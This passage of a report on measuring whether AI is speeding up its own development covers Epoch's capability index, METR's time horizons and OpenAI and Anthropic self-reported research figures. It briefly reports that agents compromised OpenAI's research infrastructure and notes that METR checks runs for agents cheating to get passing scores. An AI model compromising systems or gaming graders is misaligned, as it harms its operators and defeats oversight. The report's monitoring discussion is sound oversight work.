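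The series also leaves out most research compute, because it counts only the final training run. Epoch AI puts final runs at 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. Much of the rest went into experiments, where automated researchers would do their work. Final-run compute can also fall while total research compute grows. The final run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, while OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

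### Measuring efficiency

Analysts measure algorithmic efficiency by finding models of different ages that reach the same score and comparing the compute used to train them. The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024 and cited in the overview *Compute & Hardware*, is that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used the capability index instead of a single test and got results consistent with earlier work. Both estimates are too old to show whether automation changed the rate in 2026.

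Suppose that in 2025 a model trained with 10²⁵ operations scores 60% on a test of 100 questions. A year later, another model scores 60% after training with half as many. The compute multiplier is

10²⁵ ÷ (5 × 10²⁴) = 2

and the developer appears to have found methods twice as good.

But the test may have changed. If its makers removed 20 faulty questions that no model could answer, the new model needed only 48 correct answers out of 80 to score 60%, and would have scored 48% on the old test. Or the test may have stayed the same while 20 of its answers leaked into the training data. The new model would then score 60% by getting those 20 right and half of the other 80, although it can solve only half of the questions it has not seen. In either case, if the 2025 methods would have done equally well with half the compute, the formula gives a gain of two when there has been none.

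Retesting the old model on the new questions would expose the first error. The second is harder to detect because that requires questions no developer has seen. Developers can also use a large model to write training material for a smaller one. The smaller model then appears to need little compute, because the count includes its final training run but not the compute used to write the material.

### One scale for models that took different tests

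Individual benchmarks saturate, and models released years apart have often been tested on different ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks to address both problems. For example, an analyst can compare an old model tested only on an easy benchmark with a new model tested only on a hard one if a third model was tested on both. The third model's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is.

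Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the index borrows its formula from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The WeirdML benchmark has a slope of 0.08, so a model has to gain about 35 ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI is equally difficult but has a slope of 0.21, so the same improvement takes only about 13 points.

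Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the scores. It does not use release dates or training compute. It then scales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and gives every other model a 90% interval relative to those two. In mid-September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, which matters more for AI research, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167 to GPT-6 Astra's 164.

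The index can also help detect an acceleration. Epoch AI tests whether a trend with a single sudden bend fits the scores better than a straight line, but acknowledges that a real acceleration might be gradual.

### How big is a point?

Any claim that progress has sped up assumes that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that it doesn't. A rise from 50% to 73% on a test equals a rise from 73% to 88% only because of the formula used to convert test scores to the scale, and other formulas can fit the scores just as well. IQ has the same problem. Psychologists built the scale so that the gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145, but this doesn't show that the two gaps are equal amounts of intelligence.

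Lewis concedes that a different formula would change the details more than the overall picture. A bigger problem is that the tests change along with the models. The index shows progress speeding up in 2024, around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers also released many new benchmarks around then in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which those models are good at. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average, so part of the acceleration may come from the change in tests.

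Epoch AI had checked for this and found the same acceleration in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in METR's time horizon, but not in WeirdML. Lewis replies that the first two also mix older tests with newer, steeper ones, while WeirdML is a single test with a gentle slope. This explanation is plausible but fits the data only loosely, and Lewis calls it far from conclusive. Others object to using any single scale. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rates each model on four abilities, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI.

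The criticism does not apply to some uses of the index. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, was six to seven months behind the best closed models on its cybersecurity index. That comparison depends only on the order of the scores and the dates. But to claim that a new model represents six months of progress in two months, an analyst has to extend a trend line past every earlier model, and where that line goes depends on the scale.

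### Did Claude Mythos Preview change the pace?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index, the new model was about six months ahead of Opus 4.6. Epoch AI had not published its own score, but outsiders who converted Anthropic's results to the public scale got about 161, roughly on trend.

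Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guessed that Anthropic's index gave more weight to coding and agents. A reader pointed out that both charts used the same Anthropic data, and that the converted one only added models from other companies. On that reading, the same model could be a break in Anthropic's own trend but an ordinary step for the industry, because Anthropic had been behind.

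Todd considered five explanations for the jump. Three were chance, catching up and an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times the size, and no company could keep increasing size that much every two months. The other two explanations, which would mean a lasting change of pace, were that the model had learned general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks and that AI was making Anthropic's researchers about three times as fast. Todd thought the first three most plausible, because even the researchers' own estimates of how much AI helped them were too low to account for the jump. Anthropic also credited its human researchers but would not publish the details.

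Later scores also suggest that the best public models were improving no faster than Anthropic's models had before Mythos, at about 15 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, only about five points above the converted score for Mythos five months earlier. The comparison is rough, since the conversion could easily be off by a point or two, and it is weak evidence of the pace inside Anthropic, which METR later judged to be about double that of a year earlier. Knowing the size of the Mythos training run would have helped to settle the question, but outsiders could only guess at it from the model's price and Anthropic's total supply of chips.

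## Tracking how long a task AI agents can complete

METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks an AI agent can complete, using the time a skilled person takes to do them. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This is easier to picture than a ten-point rise on a capability index, because the points have no meaning outside the index.

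METR's two-hour figure refers to the time a task would take a person new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do, so the figure isn't how long the agent works. Most real work depends on already knowing the project, so the figure also doesn't mean that an agent could take over two hours of an employee's ordinary day.

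### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. A computer scores all the tasks.

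METR timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, as they attempted most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no timed attempts.

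Each agent then tried each task about eight times. METR marked every attempt as a success or a failure, and gave less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones. For each agent it fitted this curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it gives 80%.

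Suppose an agent produced these (invented) results:

| Time a person needs | Agent's success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 78% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 70% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 48% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 19% | 20% |

On the fitted curve, the agent's odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length, from four to one (80%) at 30 minutes to two to one at an hour and one to one (50%) at two hours. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes and its 50% horizon is two hours. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

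An agent with a two-hour horizon can reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which always solved about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step is to plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit a straight line to the logarithms. If models released six months apart had horizons of one, two and four hours, the doubling time would be six months. To convert a doubling time in months into yearly growth:

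growth per year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time)

A doubling time of seven months means that horizons grow about 3.3-fold a year. At 3.6 months they grow about tenfold.

METR does not use release dates when it calculates a horizon, so the method does not force the points onto a straight line. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) criticize much of the statistical analysis but do not dispute the exponential growth.

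### The results so far

The March 2025 paper covered models from GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds, to o3, at 110 minutes. The horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate. o3's horizon was above the long-run trend, which suggested that progress had sped up in 2024.

In January 2026 METR released a revised set of 228 tasks (METR 2026). It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and changed 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring was wrong or agents could cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time measured from 2019 stayed at 196 days, but measured from 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131.

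The same models received different estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Higher estimates for the newer models and lower ones for the older models made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and considers them an improvement overall.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Task set |
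|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | | March 2025 |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more | too uncertain to measure | January 2026 |
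| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | | November 2026 |

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, after the February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought that forecast was much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

METR published its next major revision on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The revision added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

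In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and projected that AI agents would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That is about two doublings from a 40-hour horizon. At the current rate, two doublings would take a little over seven months, so a model could reach the one-month horizon by mid-2027.

### What it takes to keep measuring

A series like this is useful only if someone keeps adding to it consistently, and each new model takes a fair amount of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process. Staff first try the model on a small practice set of tasks to choose the software that gives it tools and to fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then launch six runs on each task in a separate test set, about 1,000 runs in all. People review any run in which the agent may have cheated, for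 instance by getting a passing score without doing the task.

The runs should take about a day, but things break, and the process usually takes at least one or two weeks. Early access to a model therefore matters a great deal, because METR otherwise can't start until the public release. Early access also requires staff to set up access controls and work out how an unfamiliar system behaves, and METR still waits for the release before publishing a figure.

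As of its May 2026 update, METR had not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and it warns readers not to treat the series as a complete record of the most capable models. These gaps can distort the trend, because the line depends on a few record-setting models.

New tasks cost more, since someone has to pay people to attempt them. If four people each spend a 40-hour week on a task, that takes 160 hours of skilled work, and ten such tasks would take 1,600 hours, nearly two-thirds of the time that went into the original set. Many attempts also fail. In the 2025 paper, only 286 of the 558 timed attempts at METR's longer tasks succeeded.

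Finally, results from the old and new versions have to be connected. In January METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had covered, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. It kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and added them to the new series.

METR had also moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, which the UK's AISI developed. It ran five models on the old tasks in both systems to check whether the software affected the results, since such an effect could be mistaken for a change in the models. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in the old system. o3's horizon was 94 minutes there and 78 minutes in Inspect.

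### Why estimates blur at the top

When an agent can complete nearly every task in a test, the results give very little evidence of its limit. Suppose a stronger agent takes the test in the worked example, and the test includes nine eight-hour tasks. If the agent solves six of them, its odds of success at that length are two to one. With the odds halving each time the task length doubles, they become even at 16 hours. If it solves eight, the odds start at eight to one and become even at 64 hours. Two more successes quadruple the estimated horizon, but the test has no 64-hour task to check that estimate.

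METR reached this point early in 2026. The January tasks had narrowed the uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.5, whose upper bound fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But by the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the new set was nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6's interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, was too wide to show whether the model was slightly or much better than its predecessor. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested that the chart might soon be obsolete. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

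METR responded in November with much longer tasks, but the time estimates for these depend more on guesswork. Even in January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. People can disagree widely about how long an unfamiliar task of about a month should take, so a longer test is not necessarily more accurate.

*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a cheaper way to estimate how long tasks take people. It infers a task's difficulty from how well models do on it, then uses tasks with known human times to convert that difficulty into hours. A monitor could then add whole benchmarks without paying anyone to attempt them. But tasks that are hard for models aren't always slow for people, and the conversion is least certain for tasks longer than any that people have been timed on.

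### Are the human times good enough?

 

A blogger writing as ErnestScribbler (2026) rechecked the trend with METR's own data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The blogger objected that METR treats the human time for each task as exact, even though it ignores failed attempts and has only a few successful ones for some tasks. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong by as much as individual people's times differ, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

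The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but doesn't change the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues trust the doubling time more than any single horizon for much the same reason. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look too short, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

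Changing the tasks affects the results more than rechecking the times does. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, where task lengths are estimates of how long engineers who already know the code would take. Horizons on those tasks doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for recent models on METR's own tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem. They estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, rather than assuming the shape of the curve, and difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

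### Do the tasks resemble real work?

METR's tasks, like most benchmark tasks, are tidier than real work. To test how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR also acknowledges that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

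How long a task takes also depends heavily on how well the person knows the project. On a small set of real coding problems from METR's own work, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A task that METR would count as a full day's work might therefore take someone who knows the code an hour.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real research tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. These extrapolations are scores on Epoch AI's index converted into hours, not METR measurements. If the companies' figures reflect how fast their own staff work, their familiarity with the code could also explain much of the gap.

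Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. A fixed difference between insiders and newcomers could not easily explain this growing gap, because it would leave the growth rates equal. The slower growth is the more serious part of the criticism, though the evidence covers only a few months.

The series also provides little evidence about work outside software. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. For some tasks, the time people need is a poor guide to how difficult the task is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI struggles with some simple spatial problems and quickly finishes other tasks that would take people extremely long.

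Judgment is harder still to test, and harder to improve by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. METR included some tasks that test judgment in November, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes the results. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

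### Has AI begun to speed up its own progress?

If AI were increasingly speeding up its own development, the doubling time of the task horizon should keep getting shorter. A constant doubling time, however short, is not evidence of such a feedback loop. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. If the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, progress measured in doublings of the horizon would be about 1.9 times as fast.

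Horizons were already growing faster in 2024, too early for AI to have started the speedup, since it still wrote very little of Anthropic's code in January 2025. A likelier cause is that companies began spending much more on reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* makes this argument and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute and can no longer expand so quickly. The findings in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fit this explanation, since the metrics that sped up are mostly in programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning well.

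The scale may also have exaggerated the change. Between 2023 and early 2025, the best models' time horizon rose from a few minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That increase spans the whole range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly any harder.

The published figures also do not show a further speed-up in 2026. The latest doubling time, 3.6 months, is about 110 days. In January, METR's fit to models released since 2024 had already given 89 days with the new tasks and 109 with the old ones. The comparison is rough because the November tasks differ from both sets, but the difference between the original estimate of seven months and the latest 3.6 mostly reflects the different periods they cover.

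A real change of pace could take some time to detect. If the doubling time halved from 3.6 months to 1.8, the longest time horizon of any model would be twice what the old trend predicted after 3.6 months, and four times after 7.2. By comparison, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than five times its central estimate. Some of that error affects all models alike and cancels out when METR compares them, but one model with a surprising result would still be weak evidence that the pace had changed.

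The best evidence of acceleration would be a doubling time that kept shrinking on one fixed set of tasks for which METR had measured human completion times. Even that would not show the cause, because larger training runs could produce the same curve. The series also covers only public models and tests agents working alone. METR studies AI's effect on people's work separately, by timing developers with and without AI, and it needed access inside Anthropic to judge how fast the company's research was moving. To tell whether AI caused a faster trend, a monitor needs to know how much of the research AI was doing at the time, and the companies hold those records.

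## What companies report about their own research

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily published figures on how much of their research is done by AI.

### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published on September 6, 2026, covers the company's whole research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. At the start of the year, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher's use was worth more than $600 a day, and one in ten researchers used more than $7,000 worth a day. OpenAI values this use at the prices it charges customers, so the figures don't show what the agents cost the company to run.

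OpenAI also compared how long agents run with how long people work. Until June, the agents' total running time was shorter than the staff's working time. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That is about 25 hours, equivalent to roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher rather than three extra colleagues. Running time does not measure the quality of the work.

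OpenAI updated its figures on November 18 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Median use in October was worth $2,400 a day, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

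OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. It rose along with use of Codex, the company's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its supply of compute also grew a great deal. More compute would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks and measured it in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share. Token counts probably understate AI's role in planning, because a recommendation to cancel a project can take a few lines, while the project's code may take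 thousands.

Researchers at OpenAI ask each other for help less often, which is a simpler sign of change. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other channel run by people that picked up the questions. These declines are better evidence than the token counts are that agents have replaced some human work, though only in troubleshooting.

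### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI thinks success rates could be more useful than counts of code, but they are harder to measure. It groups tasks by how long they would probably take a person. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the latest six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

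The November figures count only tasks that agents finished without help. The Rundown AI reports that between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The mix of tasks changed, so some of that increase may come from researchers delegating more suitable tasks.

A change in the mix of tasks could greatly affect the overall success rate, because results differ so much between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference software. Suppose researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and the share of training-run checks rose from 20% to 50%. The overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% even if the agents had not improved. Such a shift is plausible, because monitoring was one of the uses that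 grew notably between January and August. A fixed set of tasks, or separate success rates for each kind of work, would show how much the agents had improved.

In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later its agents still failed to finish about two-thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. This doesn't contradict the announcement, because OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human help and sets no success rate. For the same reason, monitors can learn little from the announcement about how much work people can hand over.

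In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers gave mixed opinions of the agents. They criticized the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that were discussed in the interviews, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. If that is right, AI has begun to contribute to a stage of research that the token counts barely measure.

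OpenAI warns that overall progress will probably lag behind these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will limit it, and compute may too.

### What happened when OpenAI restricted a model

The September report also includes an unusual chart of how OpenAI's use of compute changed after it imposed new security rules. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. On August 7, it began requiring researchers to run GPT-6 Astra only in more secure environments, because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyberattack capabilities.

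In the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the next week. Compute for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in this work, and that the total fell by about 2%.

OpenAI concludes that researchers moved the chips they could no longer use on Astra to other work. A monitor who tracked only the company's most capable model would therefore have greatly overestimated the slowdown. The chart can't show how much the restrictions slowed progress, though, because an hour of compute on an older model may yield less progress.

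### What Anthropic reports about code and judgement

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, adds several measures to the company's figure for the share of code that Claude writes. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024. Anthropic says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the measure counts lines of code and ignores their quality. The comparison is also imprecise, because the article's introduction gives the same eightfold increase relative to 2021–2025, although output per engineer had already begun to climb in 2025.

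Some of the extra code is for work nobody would otherwise have done. In an earlier staff survey, Anthropic found that 27% of the work staff did with Claude's help would not otherwise have been done. Most staff said at the time that they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work.

In a March 2026 poll meant to exclude such extra work, 130 research staff estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI, on projects they would have pursued anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

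Anthropic also reports that, as judged by a Claude model, Claude succeeded without corrections at 76% of the most open-ended tasks that staff gave the company's coding agent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. On a fixed test in which a model must speed up the code that trains a small AI system, the average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Anthropic cautions that real training runs would speed up far less, but because the test stays the same, it is better suited to comparing models over time.

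Anthropic has also tested its models' research judgement. Staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 better than the researcher's choice in 51% of cases, and that of Mythos Preview better in 64%.

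A model should beat people more easily at moments chosen because people went wrong. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better than the researcher only about 20% of the time. The test is therefore evidence that Claude's research judgement is improving, but not that it is better than the researchers'.

In September Anthropic published a measure of how much of its research AI leads. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, which is close to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. In one example, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, and asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The measure weights tasks by human working time. It relies partly on ratings by Claude, and errors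 in those ratings could change the reported share or its trend.

### Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. SiliconANGLE reported in August that Anthropic defines such acceleration as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates".

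Anthropic's evidence on such questions has been thin. By February 2026, Claude had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to conclude in that month's risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job. METR judged the survey weak evidence and objected that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

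In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company concluded that it had not reached the threshold, but was less confident of this than before. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) attributes the lower confidence to saturation of the company's best tests. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low".

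A company can compare its current pace of research with its past pace or with what the pace would be now without AI. Extra chips alone could double the pace compared with the past. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be making research twice as fast as it would otherwise be, even though progress is no faster than it used to be. A monitor has to know which comparison the company is making before deciding whether it has crossed the threshold.

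Outsiders also disagree about how much AI would have to help researchers before progress doubled. Anthropic has estimated that this would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. If the staff's estimate of a fourfold gain were accurate, Anthropic would be far below the gain needed by its own estimate but close to it by Redwood's. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes a doubling.

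### Comparing the two companies

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in research | Agents run for 5.7 workdays per researcher each day (October) | AI leads 26% of the work (August) |
| Success on tasks from staff | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help (October) | 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks without corrections (May) |
| How the company groups those tasks | By the time a person would need | By how open-ended they are |
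| Who judges success | An AI classifier | A Claude model |
| Output | Experiments per researcher at a record (August) | Eight times as much code per engineer as in 2024 (second quarter) |
| Staff opinion | Median of 101 people would give up 40% of their team for three months of the best agents | Median of 130 people estimate four times the output |

Almost none of these figures use the same units. Agents could run for many hours while leading very little of the research, so the measures in the first row could move in opposite directions. The companies also group tasks differently, and their staff may delegate different work, so Anthropic's 76% doesn't mean that Claude is better than OpenAI's agents.

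The staff surveys are a little easier to compare. A manager who would only just agree to give up 40% of a team presumably thinks the other 60% with agents would get as much done as the whole team without agents. That would make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive, far short of the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll. But people may answer a question about losing colleagues more cautiously than one about their own output, so the gap may come mostly from the wording.

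The companies do not agree on what recursive self-improvement means. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) notes that some developers use the term whenever AI helps to improve models, while others use it only for fully autonomous improvement. Two companies that have automated the same amount of work could therefore report very different progress towards it.

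Some other companies report less detail that can be compared. Elon Musk said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as xAI improved its Grok models, but he gave no number that anyone could track. Google is a partial exception, since Naam compared internal data from Google with OpenAI's figures for the length of research tasks that agents can complete.

### Can readers trust the figures?

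Readers can check the public benchmark scores that the companies cite, but not the more important figures about the companies' own research, which depend on private code and on records of what staff asked agents to do. When an AI model also grades the work, an outsider would need a sample of the sessions to check whether it grades too generously. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor measures like these, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

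A company can also stop publishing or change what it counts. OpenAI says it will keep reporting its progress even if no law requires it to, but that its approach will change as its methods do. Between September and November, its success figures stopped including tasks that needed human help. The new measure is stricter and probably better, but anyone who compared the two reports without noticing the change would underestimate the improvement.

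So far, both companies have published some awkward facts. OpenAI disclosed that agents had compromised its infrastructure, and Anthropic's August report described a stronger model that the company did not plan to release (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*). The blogger thezvi had been sceptical of such reports but came to value them, as *Anthropic Risk Report* explains, because Anthropic revealed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. That praise depended on the assumption that the company was not leaving out the worst.

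It is hard to predict which numbers a company would want to hide, because a high degree of automation may impress customers and investors but worry regulators. OpenAI reused its figure of 3.1 agent workdays in *The work now within reach*, an essay about how businesses can afford to do more as AI improves. A company that sells agents has a reason to choose measures that make the agents look productive, even if it also wants to inform the public.

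The companies themselves say they report on their research to support public oversight. OpenAI wants an informed debate and common standards of measurement, and it favours a law requiring all developers to track their progress. Anthropic says the public needs more information while the world considers whether to slow AI development, and it has urged competitors to publish similar measures.

Both companies also withhold information. OpenAI cites security and the protection of proprietary information, and Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers. The concern about helping competitors will grow if automation succeeds, because a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would then be worth more to them.

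## Turning the evidence into a single speed-up figure

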